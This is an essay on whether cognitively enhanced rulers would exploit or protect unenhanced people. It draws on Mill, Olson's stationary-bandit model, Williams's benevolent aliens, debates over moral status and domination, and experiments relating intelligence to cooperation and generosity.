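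John Stuart Mill was unhappy with both sides of the quarrel between his father, James Mill, and Macaulay. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that his father should have told Macaulay he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise, according to Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014). In *A System of Logic*, he called the geometrical method in politics an error peculiar to studious minds. But he also complained that Macaulay's reliance on experience would have excluded Newton and Laplace from physics, according to Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic*. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* probably describes his father's theory most fairly, as a "worst-case model". Engineers use such models to decide how strong a bridge should be, without expecting the worst storm every day.

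The younger Mill's argument against relying on guardians applies even if they are unselfish. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people's rights and interests are secure only when those people are able and inclined to stand up for them. His example was British workers, most of whom could not vote. He did not think members of Parliament wanted to sacrifice workers' interests to their own, but he doubted that any of them ever looked at a question from a worker's point of view. On strikes, he thought nearly all the leading members were convinced that the employers were right. When the people affected are absent, those in power may overlook or misunderstand their interests.

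### Incentives and selection

A ruler could fail the people she rules in this way because of what she stands to gain, because of the kind of person who becomes a ruler, because self-interest distorts her judgement, or because nobody tells her when she is wrong. These causes often occur together, but they affect different rulers and need different remedies.

A ruler has an incentive to exploit people when she gains by it and nobody can punish her. That incentive affects her only if she wants what she would gain. A guardian who cared about the unenhanced exactly as much as about herself would have no reason to take a field from them just because she could. Very few people are like that, and someone who cares about others somewhat less than about herself will still take the field if she would gain much more from it than they would lose. James Mill wanted short terms of office because they change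 this calculation without requiring rulers to become better people.

Incentives can also work on motives other than greed. A ruler who would never enrich herself may still take the best land for her children, or for enhanced people in general. Parochial altruism, or altruism toward one's own group but not outsiders, can give her as strong a reason to exploit outsiders as greed does, and, as Hume saw, she may feel less shame about it.

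Selection, meaning who gets power in the first place, could produce selfish rulers even if power changed nobody and most enhanced people were kind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 enhanced people, 100 enjoy dominating others. Half of those 100 seek power, but only one in twenty of the other 900 do. People who enjoy dominating others then make up more than half of those seeking power (50 of 95), though they are only a tenth of the group.

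Competition for power can make this worse if domineering people are also readier to use force. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1993) wrote that those who carry out coups have mostly made themselves the next dictators. Some of them may have begun with better intentions, so we cannot tell from their record how much was due to the kind of people who seize power and how much to the effect of holding it. Psychologists have studied that effect in experiments.

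Selection can also favour sincere people who are badly suited to the job. Anyone eager to run other people's lives for their own good is likely to be unusually confident that she knows how. Choosing guardians by lot would largely remove both kinds of bias, if people who did not want to rule could not easily refuse. But it would not change their incentives, since a guardian chosen by lot could still profit from her position.

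### Self-serving judgement and missing complaints

A guardian who sincerely wants what is best for the unenhanced still has to decide what that is, and her own advantage may influence her decision without her noticing. Bentham called this "interest-begotten prejudice". James Mill, in his Encyclopædia Britannica article, expected it to appear above all in judgements about whether people can govern themselves. He said that rulers who do not share the people's interests will always describe the people as incapable, because the rulers would otherwise have no excuse for keeping power. Such rulers, he added, have the strongest interest in deceiving themselves as well as others. He compared them with the clergy before the Reformation, who kept the Bible from laypeople, saying they would misunderstand it, and who would have lost much of their authority if laypeople had read it.

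Self-serving bias affects sincere rulers as well as hypocrites, but only if they have something to lose. Enhanced guardians would regularly have to decide whether the unenhanced were ready to manage without them. If saying yes meant losing their homes and standing, they might keep concluding that more time was needed. Greater intelligence might help them notice that they were rationalising, or it might only make their rationalisations more convincing.

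Mill's suspicion does not prove that rulers who benefit from their power are wrong about what their subjects need. A surgeon paid for each operation may be right that a patient needs one, and patients deal with the conflict of interest by asking another doctor. The unenhanced would need a second opinion from someone who understood them and gained nothing from their dependence, but such a person might be hard to find if every expert belonged to the ruling group.

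Even a guardian with no self-interest or bias would make mistakes and need to hear about them. Suppose she moves the unenhanced from damp, scattered villages to warm new towns with good hospitals. Their health improves, but they have lost their neighbours and many are miserable. They can complain only to the officials who planned the towns, and those officials report that the project has gone well. If the residents could leave or vote her out, she would see her mistake when they did, but they can do neither, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. If they also depend on the officials for favours, some will pretend to be happy.

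Missing complaints can harm subjects even when their guardian is not selfish, which is close to what John Stuart Mill had in mind when he wrote about workers and strikes. But a sincere guardian would want to know about her mistakes, and she could run anonymous surveys, send inspectors who had no part in the plan, or let some people stay in their villages and compare the results. An enhanced ruler might also recognise unhappiness more quickly than any human official. A selfish ruler has little reason to look for complaints that do not affect him.

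### The stationary bandit

Olson argued that selfish rulers often do better by protecting their subjects. James Mill had assumed that such rulers would ruin them. Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits, and defeated a large roving force led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why they would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and soon left.

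A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. People then have little reason to plant or build, and before long there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only a share each year, since his subjects will work if they can keep the rest. He also gains by stopping them from killing and maiming one another, because dead or injured subjects produce less for him to tax. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

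Macaulay had noticed part of this in 1829. He wrote that a patient ruler who wants a growing revenue will remove restraints on trade and make property secure, and he suspected that Prussia owed its excellent commercial policy to an absolute king's wish to get rich.

Olson called a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an "encompassing interest", and its size determines how well he treats them. If he collects half of any increase in their income, he will pay for a canal only if it raises their income by at least twice its cost. He would not build a canal that costs 10 and raises income by 15, because he would recover only 7.5, even though the country as a whole would benefit. He also sets taxes at the level that brings in the most revenue. Olson saw no natural limit to how much the ruler would spend, because even one with all the palaces he wants may still want a larger army and more territory.

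McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, modeled this formally. Their autocrat limits his theft and pays for public goods because his revenue depends on what his territory produces. They also proved that a ruling majority that earned its living in the market would take less from everyone else than the autocrat would, because its members lose wages as well as tax revenue when output falls.

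The bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a field is worth 100 to him if he seizes it now, and brings him 5 a year in tax if he leaves it alone. Ignoring that people usually prefer money sooner, he will leave it alone if he expects to rule for thirty years and collect 150, but seize it if he expects to rule for only ten and collect 50. Olson says an autocrat with no reason to think about the future turns back into a roving bandit. Enhancement might help, since a ruler who expected to live for centuries would have a good reason to look after his subjects' property. But his subjects could not rely on a promise never to seize it, because an autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce it.

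The ruler's subjects also could not count on a revolt if he broke his word. Someone who joins a rebellion among a million people bears all the risk of taking part but receives only about a millionth of the benefit, so he may well stay at home even if everyone would be better off without the ruler. Olson therefore thought it was a mistake to expect people to overthrow an autocrat merely because he makes them suffer.

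### An illustration: what a little altruism buys

Olson's ruler is purely selfish. An invented example shows what changes if he cares somewhat about his subjects, first while he lives on their taxes and then when he could do without them.

Suppose that subjects produce 100 units when they pay no tax and that their output falls steadily as the tax rate rises. At a tax rate t, output is 100(1 − t). The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), and the subjects keep 100(1 − t)². He gives a weight a to each unit that they keep, so a ruler with a = 1/4 values four units in their hands as much as one unit in his own. He chooses t to maximise his own income plus a times theirs, and for any a up to 1/2 his best rate is

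t = (1 − 2a)/(2 − 2a).

Now suppose he can also drive the subjects off the land, leaving them nothing, and earn R by using it another way. He does this when R is greater than the value he places on the taxed arrangement, including the weight he gives to the subjects' income. That value is 25 for the purely selfish ruler. For the ruler with a = 1/4, it is 22.2 plus a quarter of 44.4, or 33.3.

| Weight on subjects' income (a) | Tax rate | Ruler collects | Subjects keep | Ruler displaces them if R is above |
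|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/10 | 44.4% | 24.7 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| 1/4 | 33.3% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 50 |

While the ruler needs his subjects, a little altruism on his part helps them greatly. With a = 1/4, he gives up less than 3 units and they gain more than 19. A small cut from the selfish ruler's tax rate encourages people to produce more, which recovers nearly all the revenue he gave up. If he lowers the rate from 50 to 49 per cent, he loses 0.01 units and his subjects gain about 1.

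The same altruism protects his subjects only weakly once he no longer needs them, because it raises the return the land must earn without them before he displaces them only from 25 to 33.3. If the land could earn 40 without them, the ruler with a = 1/4 would remove them, gaining 17.8 while they lost all 44.4 of their income. Many landlords in the Scottish Highlands made a similar choice in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, evicting their tenants when sheep farming promised higher rents than the tenants could pay. Enhanced rulers might face this choice often, since the unenhanced would probably produce little by their standards and occupy land that the enhanced could use.

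The figures depend on many simplifications. The ruler is secure, nobody resists, and evicting people costs him nothing. He provides no public goods, does not care about his reputation, and stays equally concerned for his subjects however long he rules. The example also measures his subjects' interests by income alone, giving no value to their freedom or their attachment to the place where they live. If he faced resistance or felt shame over evicting people, he would need a larger return before he tried it.

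The example also assumes that the ruler values each unit of his subjects' income equally, however poor they are. Because he values a unit of their income only 1/4 as much as a unit of his own, he gives them nothing once he has displaced them. Many mildly selfish people would not let others starve. Suppose instead that doubling someone's income matters equally at any starting point, and that he cares a quarter as much about a doubling for his subjects as about one for himself. He would then give them a fifth of whatever the land earned. If it earned 50 they would get 10, but if it earned 1,000 they would get 200, much more than they kept as taxpayers. People who expect abundance to make the enhanced generous have something like this in mind. The subjects would still be less secure than before, because they would be living on an allowance. If a ruler with a = 1/4 stopped caring about them,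 their income would fall to nothing, whereas if they still paid taxes it would fall from 44.4 to 25.

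## How a well-meaning ruler could still act against the ruled

Suppose the ruler who could drive his subjects off the land came to value a unit in their hands exactly as much as one in his own. He would then be impartial, but he would still clear the land if it could produce more than 100 units for somebody else. An impartial ruler may sacrifice his subjects' good for a larger good elsewhere as readily as he sacrifices his own.

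### Williams's benevolent aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, imagined rulers of roughly this kind. Reasonable, extremely benevolent aliens arrive on Earth, and they are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that they need to run these societies themselves, because too much cultural independence, or too much self-assertion by one species, causes instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of as much of our culture as peace requires.

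Williams expected humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators would appeal to principles they shared with the aliens, and they might well be right by those principles, since the aliens mean well, know more and hurt nobody. The resisters would appeal to loyalty. Williams compared them to an ethnic group, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a people that wants to absorb it.

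Williams then imagined that the aliens, having studied our history, might decide that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He did not claim that benevolent aliens would think this, but he argued that collaborators who disagreed with them could never be sure that their own reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thought "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left to ask.

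The aliens' first plan could be paternalism, since humans might live better without some of their prejudices. If human lives are worth living, the second plan could not be paternalism, because its benefits would go to whoever came after the humans. Yet the same concern for everyone's welfare could lead the aliens to adopt either plan. Humans who had sensibly trusted them with the first might get no warning before the second.

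### Impartial concern and loyalty

A loyal guardian gives extra weight to the good of the people she rules, as a lawyer does for a client, while an impartial guardian counts them equally with everyone else, including the enhanced and perhaps people not yet born. Impartiality protects the ruled from her greed and from favoritism toward her own family, but she may still put the place where they live to another use if that would do more good overall.

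Imagine a valley that is home to 1,000 unenhanced people, whose lives are each worth 50 units of welfare. If it could instead support 1,000 enhanced people with lives worth 500 units each, a ruler who simply added up welfare would favour replacing the residents if this did less than 450,000 units of harm. She could do so while believing that a unit of welfare matters equally whoever enjoys it. Other impartial rulers would refuse because they thought everyone had an equal right not to be removed. Williams's story is therefore most threatening if the rulers care only about total welfare.

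Williams had in mind utilitarians, especially Peter Singer, who judge actions from the standpoint of an ideal observer aware of everyone's suffering. He thought that anyone who felt all that suffering, even for a moment, would want to destroy the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that this would be true only of someone who ignored happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that such an observer would be in too much torment for the world's pleasures to console him. Singer's reply seems right about utilitarianism, which requires people to weigh suffering against happiness. But Grau's point is a better warning about rulers, because someone with hugely enhanced empathy might be too distressed to weigh the two.

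Savulescu also rejects loyalty to the species. According to Grau, he argues that being human depends on chromosomes and on who can breed with whom, and that it has no more moral importance than race. He thinks what matters morally is being a person, with capacities such as consciousness and reason. He says we would hardly mind if half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, so species cannot be what we value.

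Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours. He also objects that Savulescu skips the harder case, in which the aliens only want to reform us. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify fighting back against aliens who want to kill us, but Grau thinks this doesn't answer Williams, who asked whether believers in universal principles could give a *moral* reason to resist. Singer says more bluntly that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge really found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with the judge.

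Williams's best evidence for loyalty was that we rush to save people from a burning building knowing only that they are human. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) vary this example in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. If the people inside are permanently unconscious, we feel much less urge to mobilise every resource. If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a kindly alien with all the capacities of a person, they think we must save the alien. Being human might decide the choice only when both are persons. They suggest that a shared biological and cultural history could justify preferring the human, but conclude that it gives only a weak reason to do so.

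How the unenhanced are treated depends on whether their rulers would feel any such loyalty. Williams defended loyalty to one's own kind, which would let the aliens side with aliens just as it would let humans side with humans. Enhanced rulers who saw themselves as a new kind of being could use his argument to put the unenhanced second. Loyalty based on shared history would serve the unenhanced better, since the two groups would have nearly all their history in common. But if that loyalty gave the rulers only a weak reason to spare the valley, it would probably not save it when 450,000 units of welfare were at stake.

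### Beings who might count for more

The ruler who emptied the valley did not think her subjects mattered less, but she might come to think so if enhancement raised moral status, which is how much a being's interests and rights count against those of others. Most of us would save a person from a fire before a cat. If the moral status of the enhanced were as far above that of persons as persons' is above that of cats, a conscientious ruler might be right to sacrifice the unenhanced for the enhanced.

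In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status. He suggested that everyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account has the same status, however well they do it. A being who did both superbly would be an enhanced person, not a member of a higher category. Buchanan admitted that his doubt might only show a lack of imagination, but he saw no reason to believe in a higher status until somebody could describe what would earn it.

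Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that we should not expect to be able to describe a moral status higher than that of persons. If that status depends on a kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood the reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He thinks "post-persons", beings with this higher status, are probably possible, because rocks, sheep and persons already occupy three levels and it would be surprising if no improvement in reasoning, however vast, led to a fourth.

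Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserved, so his worry does not depend on any abuse of power. We accept sacrificing a few people to prevent a catastrophe, such as workers at a nuclear plant whose deaths would save a town. But we do not accept killing people in experiments merely because the discoveries would be valuable, though we do this to monkeys. Agar considers two explanations for this extra protection. People might have it because they can reason about what to do, in which case they would keep it whoever else existed. Or they might have it because nobody ranks above them, in which case they would lose it as soon as somebody did. He thinks the second explanation more likely, and warns that we would be ideal subjects for post-persons' medical research because we would be closely related to them. He concludes that it would be wrong to create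 post-persons.

Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of post-persons but not to Agar's conclusion. Agar predicts how post-persons would treat us from how we treat animals, but we often mistreat animals, whereas he assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. If morality required them to compensate us for what they took, we might end up no worse off. Douglas adds that the richness of their lives could outweigh even uncompensated harms to us. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he argues that the overall distribution of protection from harm need not get worse, even if ordinary humans were less protected. Only the argument about compensation should comfort the unenhanced, because the others might justify creating post-persons even if the unenhanced ended up worse off.

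Agar's three levels of status are weak evidence for a fourth, especially since persons drew up the ranking and put themselves at the top. He also thinks we should defer to the enhanced about status, provided they are sincere. This is hard to accept, because what Bentham called interest-begotten prejudice would be strongest when they judged their own status. Agar observes that a being of lower status might notice only that its own kind suffered more often, without understanding why, but victims of ordinary exploitation would notice the same thing.

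Equal status might not protect the unenhanced either. The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends the view that all sentient beings have the same status but those with more or stronger interests are owed more (described in Douglas, *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, 2012). A ruler who held this view could deny that she was superior to anyone and still save the enhanced first because she thought they had more to lose.

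### The good despot and the paternal government

A guardian who cared only about the ruled would pose none of these dangers, but John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant objected even to rule by such a guardian.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill attacked the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if we could guarantee a good despot. To govern well, the despot would have to know what was happening in every district and choose the right officials for each, which Mill thought would take "superhuman mental activity". Enhanced guardians might have it. Mill's deeper objection was that people who decide nothing outside their own households have little reason to learn about public affairs or think hard about them. He expected their sympathies to shrink too, because people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. In an advanced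 country, he wrote, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it saps people's energy more thoroughly. His example was Augustus, whose mild rule prepared the Romans for the tyranny of Tiberius.

A thoughtful despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press and public debate. Mill replied that public opinion would then form and sooner or later oppose him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional monarch. If he did not, he would have to silence his subjects or govern despite their lasting hostility.

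Mill may have exaggerated the damage passivity would do, which is partly a question of fact. Most citizens of large democracies do little in politics beyond voting, and many find plenty to think about in their work, families and hobbies. Guardians who accepted Mill's point could also let the unenhanced run schools, parks and local roads. If self-rule were valuable only because it exercises the mind, clever guardians could probably provide that exercise in another way.

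In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. Such a government treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. The ruler judges how they ought to be happy, and they rely on his kindness for him to want them to be happy at all. Kant held that each person may seek happiness in his own way, as long as he leaves others the same freedom. A ruler who forces happiness on a subject therefore wrongs him even if the policy works, regardless of its effect on the subject's character.

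This limits what a ruler may do, but it gives the ruled no means of stopping her, since Kant also denied that subjects may rebel. It also doesn't fully answer Wikler, who thinks that normal adults would resemble children in a society built for enhanced minds. Kantians could reply that an adult who can still set her own goals is not a child, but they would then have to explain, as liberals must, how much danger would justify stepping in.

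### The kind master and the God machine

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is so good-natured that he never interferes. The slave may go where he likes and work at what he likes, but the master could step in tomorrow if his mood changed. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person ever uses it. Even while the master leaves him alone, the slave has reason to watch his master's moods and flatter him. On Pettit's view, a law need not dominate the people who live under it if they control how it is made and applied.

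In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow applies this idea to a thought experiment from Savulescu and Persson's *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012). The God machine is an immensely powerful computer that predicts people's decisions. When someone is about to decide on a seriously immoral act, such as murder, it changes their motives so that they never form the intention. It leaves everyone else alone. Savulescu and Persson argue that people who choose to act morally lose no freedom. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they point out that the law already forbids murder, and argue that if making it impossible is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that the machine would leave us with extensive freedom.

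Sparrow thinks the machine would leave us with no freedom. If it could remove a murderous intention, it could remove any other, so everyone would live under a power like a kind master's, including people who would never hurt anyone. The machine as described protects victims from other people, so it is not paternalistic. A guardian's version would also stop people from harming themselves, which would give it far more reasons to intervene.

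Sparrow also objects to changing people's values by altering their brains, because whoever does it doesn't have to give them reasons. A teacher who wants to change a pupil's values does have to offer reasons, and must in principle be ready to answer objections, some of which might change her own mind. The same complaint applies to Williams's aliens, who could painlessly remove human prejudices without having to persuade any human that these were prejudices, and so without finding out whether they themselves were wrong.

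Whether the God machine dominates anyone seems to depend on who controls it. If nobody could reprogram it and it could only prevent murders, it would be rather like a natural obstacle, and people would not be subject to anyone's will. If people could vote out the assembly that set its rules, it would be closer to a law. Sparrow's argument is strongest when a guardian can change the settings whenever she likes.

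Guardians also could not end domination by declining to govern. On Pettit's definition, enhanced neighbours who never interfered with the unenhanced would still be their masters if nothing could stop them from interfering at will. Sparrow (2023) argues this way about superintelligent computers in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, and thinks that even well-treated humans would be their pets. The unenhanced would need some check on the enhanced whether or not the enhanced claimed to be their guardians.

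Sparrow still concedes that a sufficiently precise God machine might be justified all things considered, because the harms it prevented would be so serious. He therefore treats domination as a grave loss that preventing such harms could outweigh.

### What self-rule is worth

Welfarists, who hold that what matters morally is how well people's lives go, can count the unpleasantness of being at someone's mercy as a harm. But they add that people gladly give up some control when the benefits are large. Millions of Indians have left a democracy to work in the monarchies of the Persian Gulf, where they have no vote but earn several times as much. If guardians could end poverty and cure cancer, many of us might consider the vote a small thing to give up. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) similarly argues that people who prize the freedom to do wrong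 still have to explain why good conduct is not worth more than that freedom.

But the migrant exercised self-rule when she chose to give up a vote for higher wages, and she can usually go home. Her choice shows that she values the wages more than the vote, but it does not entitle anyone to impose the same exchange on her sister, who stayed behind.

In the earlier example of guardianship, welfare was 60 under self-rule, 75 under caring guardians and 30 under uncaring ones. If ruling oneself is worth a further 5, guardianship is the better choice only when the chance of getting caring guardians is above seven in nine, instead of two in three. If ruling oneself is worth more than 15, self-rule is better even when the guardians are certain to care. But if caring guardians could raise welfare to 200, ruling oneself would have to be worth more than 140 for self-rule to be better than their rule.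 Anyone who gives ruling oneself a fixed value must therefore accept that sufficiently capable and caring guardians could raise welfare enough to outweigh it.

Welfarists accept weighing the benefits of guardianship against the loss of self-rule. Kantians think this is a mistake, because a competent adult's right to run her own life limits what others may do to her, and benefits she never agreed to cannot override that right. Better evidence about guardians would not settle that dispute, but it could be more useful to people who are willing to weigh self-rule against other goods and disagree about how much it matters. They would also find it easier to agree on an experiment with guardians if the ruled could end it, because anyone who had undervalued self-rule could then take her freedom back.

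## Would greater intelligence make rulers more altruistic?

If greater intelligence already leads people to make more sacrifices for others, cognitive enhancement alone might produce fairly kind rulers. Philosophers argued about whether reasoning makes people kinder long before anyone tried to measure the effect.

### Reasoning and the expanding circle

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for optimism in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thought our ancestors first cared about their relatives and about people who could return a favour. Once they lived in groups and could talk, they also had to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants more meat can't persuade the others by saying that he would benefit. He has to offer a reason they could accept, such as that whoever makes the kill deserves more, and that reason will count against him when somebody else makes the kill.

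Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who accepts that her interests don't matter more than her neighbour's merely because they are hers may then ask why her tribe's interests matter more than another tribe's. If she finds no relevant difference, her preference for her own tribe starts to look arbitrary. Enhanced rulers should be quicker to notice when such preferences are arbitrary, and might see no reason why an unenhanced person's toothache should count for less than an enhanced person's.

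The British philosopher John Harris also expects moral progress to come mainly from better thinking. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) replies to Thomas Douglas, who had suggested that weakening people's strong aversion to certain racial groups might improve their motives. Harris doubts that this aversion is a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. He argues that racists usually hold beliefs about the people they dislike, and that education and clear thinking can correct the false ones. He says racism has declined dramatically over the past hundred years, and credits education, public disapproval, greater knowledge and legislation.

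Two of those four causes, public disapproval and legislation, put pressure on racists from outside. If the unenhanced could neither punish nor shame their rulers, they would have to rely on the other two, education and knowledge.

Studies of voters offer some support for the optimists. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, cite a review which concluded that better-informed citizens are more tolerant and more active in public life. They argue that cognitive enhancement, especially together with education, could therefore make people better citizens. But they acknowledge that people can use greater intelligence to defend their prejudices, and that two sides can move further apart while looking at the same evidence.

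A ruler could also refuse to step onto Singer's escalator without making a logical mistake. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher whom Singer admires, thought that argument could not refute an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. The egoist would contradict himself if he claimed that his happiness matters more than other people's from everyone's point of view, but he doesn't have to claim that.

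### Hume's objection

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that our passions determine what we ultimately want, and that we use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want. On this view, greater intelligence would make rulers better at achieving their aims, whether they wanted glory or wanted the unenhanced to flourish.

Hume's view allows that knowledge can improve behaviour, since people who do harm by mistake may stop when they learn the truth. Most people have some sympathy for others, so Harris may be right that correcting false beliefs often makes people behave better. But a ruler with no sympathy for the unenhanced would not acquire any just by learning more about them.

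Whether reasoning could make such a ruler care depends partly on whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. Internalists think they do. If a woman says she ought to help her neighbour but has no inclination to, internalists doubt that she means it. Externalists think she might mean it and still not care, much as someone can know the rules of etiquette and have no wish to follow them.

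Internalism alone would not show that Singer is right. Hume believed that moral judgements move people, and he argued against the rationalists that, because reason alone cannot move us, morality does not come from reason alone. Optimists about intelligence need to show both that reasoning can lead a ruler to a moral judgement whatever she wanted beforehand and that the judgement will then motivate her. Otherwise, a ruler without sympathy may never sincerely make the judgement, or she may know exactly what she owes the unenhanced and feel nothing about it.

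Even if both are true, the motive might be too weak to make much difference. Harris himself writes that ethical expertise is being better at knowing the good, which is not the same as "being better at being good". He mentions weakness of will and the many other purposes that occupy most of us. An enhanced ruler might sincerely agree that the unenhanced deserved better housing and still devote her life to astronomy.

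No experiment can settle whether moral judgements motivate by themselves, but the two sides have reason to expect different behaviour. If reasoning creates concern for others, more intelligent people should tend to be more generous even when they gain nothing from it. If reasoning only serves the ends people already have, their intelligence should make the biggest difference when being generous benefits them.

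### Cooperation without kindness

A purely selfish person may treat others well because she expects to deal with them again. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player who expects to play only once will defect, because she gets more that way whatever the other player does.

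If the game may go on, she also has to think about later rounds. Let w be the weight she gives to each round compared with the one before it, so that w is higher if she is more patient or expects the game to last longer. Suppose the other player cooperates until she defects and then defects for ever. She gets 3 in every round if she cooperates. If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good for her when

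3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A selfish player who gives the next round at least half the weight of this one can therefore do as well by cooperating, without caring about the other player at all.

If the weaker player cannot retaliate, the stronger one gets 5 in every round by exploiting him and only 3 by cooperating, so she does better by exploiting him whatever the value of w. If he can retaliate by reducing her payoff by p in every later round, she will cooperate only if w is at least 2/p. His retaliation must therefore reduce her payoff by more than 2 a round, because otherwise even the most patient ruler would gain by exploiting him.

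Patience can also harm people who can retaliate, because it gives a ruler more reason to disarm them. If she could permanently remove their power to retaliate, she would get 5 instead of 3 in every round from the next one on, which is worth 2w/(1 − w) to her now. She would give up as much as 2 to disarm them if w is 0.5, and as much as 18 if w is 0.9. Greater intelligence might make her more patient and also better at finding ways to disarm them.

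Altruism protects subjects who cannot retaliate. Suppose cooperation gives a ruler and her subject 3 units each, while exploitation gives her 5 and him 0. If she gives a weight a to each unit he gets, she values cooperation at 3 + 3a and exploitation at 5. She will cooperate only if a is at least 2/3, so in this example mild concern for him would not be enough. How much she values the future doesn't affect this result, because he cannot retaliate later. In repeated games, where partners can retaliate, intelligent people could cooperate more because they value the future more, so an experiment that found more cooperation would not show that they care more about anyone.

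### What happens in repeated games

More intelligent groups seem to cooperate more when the same players meet repeatedly. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) combined results from prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive. But universities with high scores also differ from others in wealth and many other ways, and averages cannot show which students cooperated.

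Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the effect of intelligence more directly by sorting people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise much alike. Across all versions of the experiment, the subjects were 792 University of Warwick students, and hardly any guessed how they had been sorted. In the main version, students played for money against a series of anonymous partners, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. If both players cooperated, each got 48, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12.

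At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. As they gained experience, the more intelligent group came to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the other group stayed at about 40 per cent. Proto and colleagues found that the less intelligent group more often defected straight after both partners had cooperated, risking large gains in later rounds for an extra 2 points. In a different game, where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, the two groups did equally well. *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, by the same three economists, emphasises attention and working memory, whereas much earlier research emphasised trust and altruism.

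The more intelligent students answered a defection with another defection at least as often as the other group did. When the experimenters asked students afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session. Cooperation could still have been worthwhile, because with these payoffs the threat of lasting retaliation makes it so whenever the chance of another round is above 8 per cent. Evidently, passing that threshold does not guarantee that people will trust each other enough to cooperate.

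Students with lower intelligence scores earned more in mixed groups than when they played only with one another, which is encouraging for people who might live among the enhanced. Proto and colleagues saw no sign that the more intelligent students were exploiting them. Perhaps the better players taught the others to cooperate. But every student could punish a partner who cheated, and nobody knew their partner's score.

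The same economists and a colleague later told players how intelligent their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. They also used a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different way of doing it. When the two outcomes were fairly equal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, but when the outcomes were more unequal, they gave way. Enhanced rulers would know they were dealing with less able people, so these results probably fit their situation better than experiments in which nobody knew how intelligent their partners were.

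### Giving when nothing comes back

A dictator game comes closer to measuring altruism. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who cannot refuse or respond. The results are mixed. In a review of these and similar games, *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous, two that found no relationship and three in which they were more generous. In one of the last three, by Chen and colleagues (2013), students with higher scores on the maths part of the SAT gave more in a dictator game, but those with higher university grades gave less.

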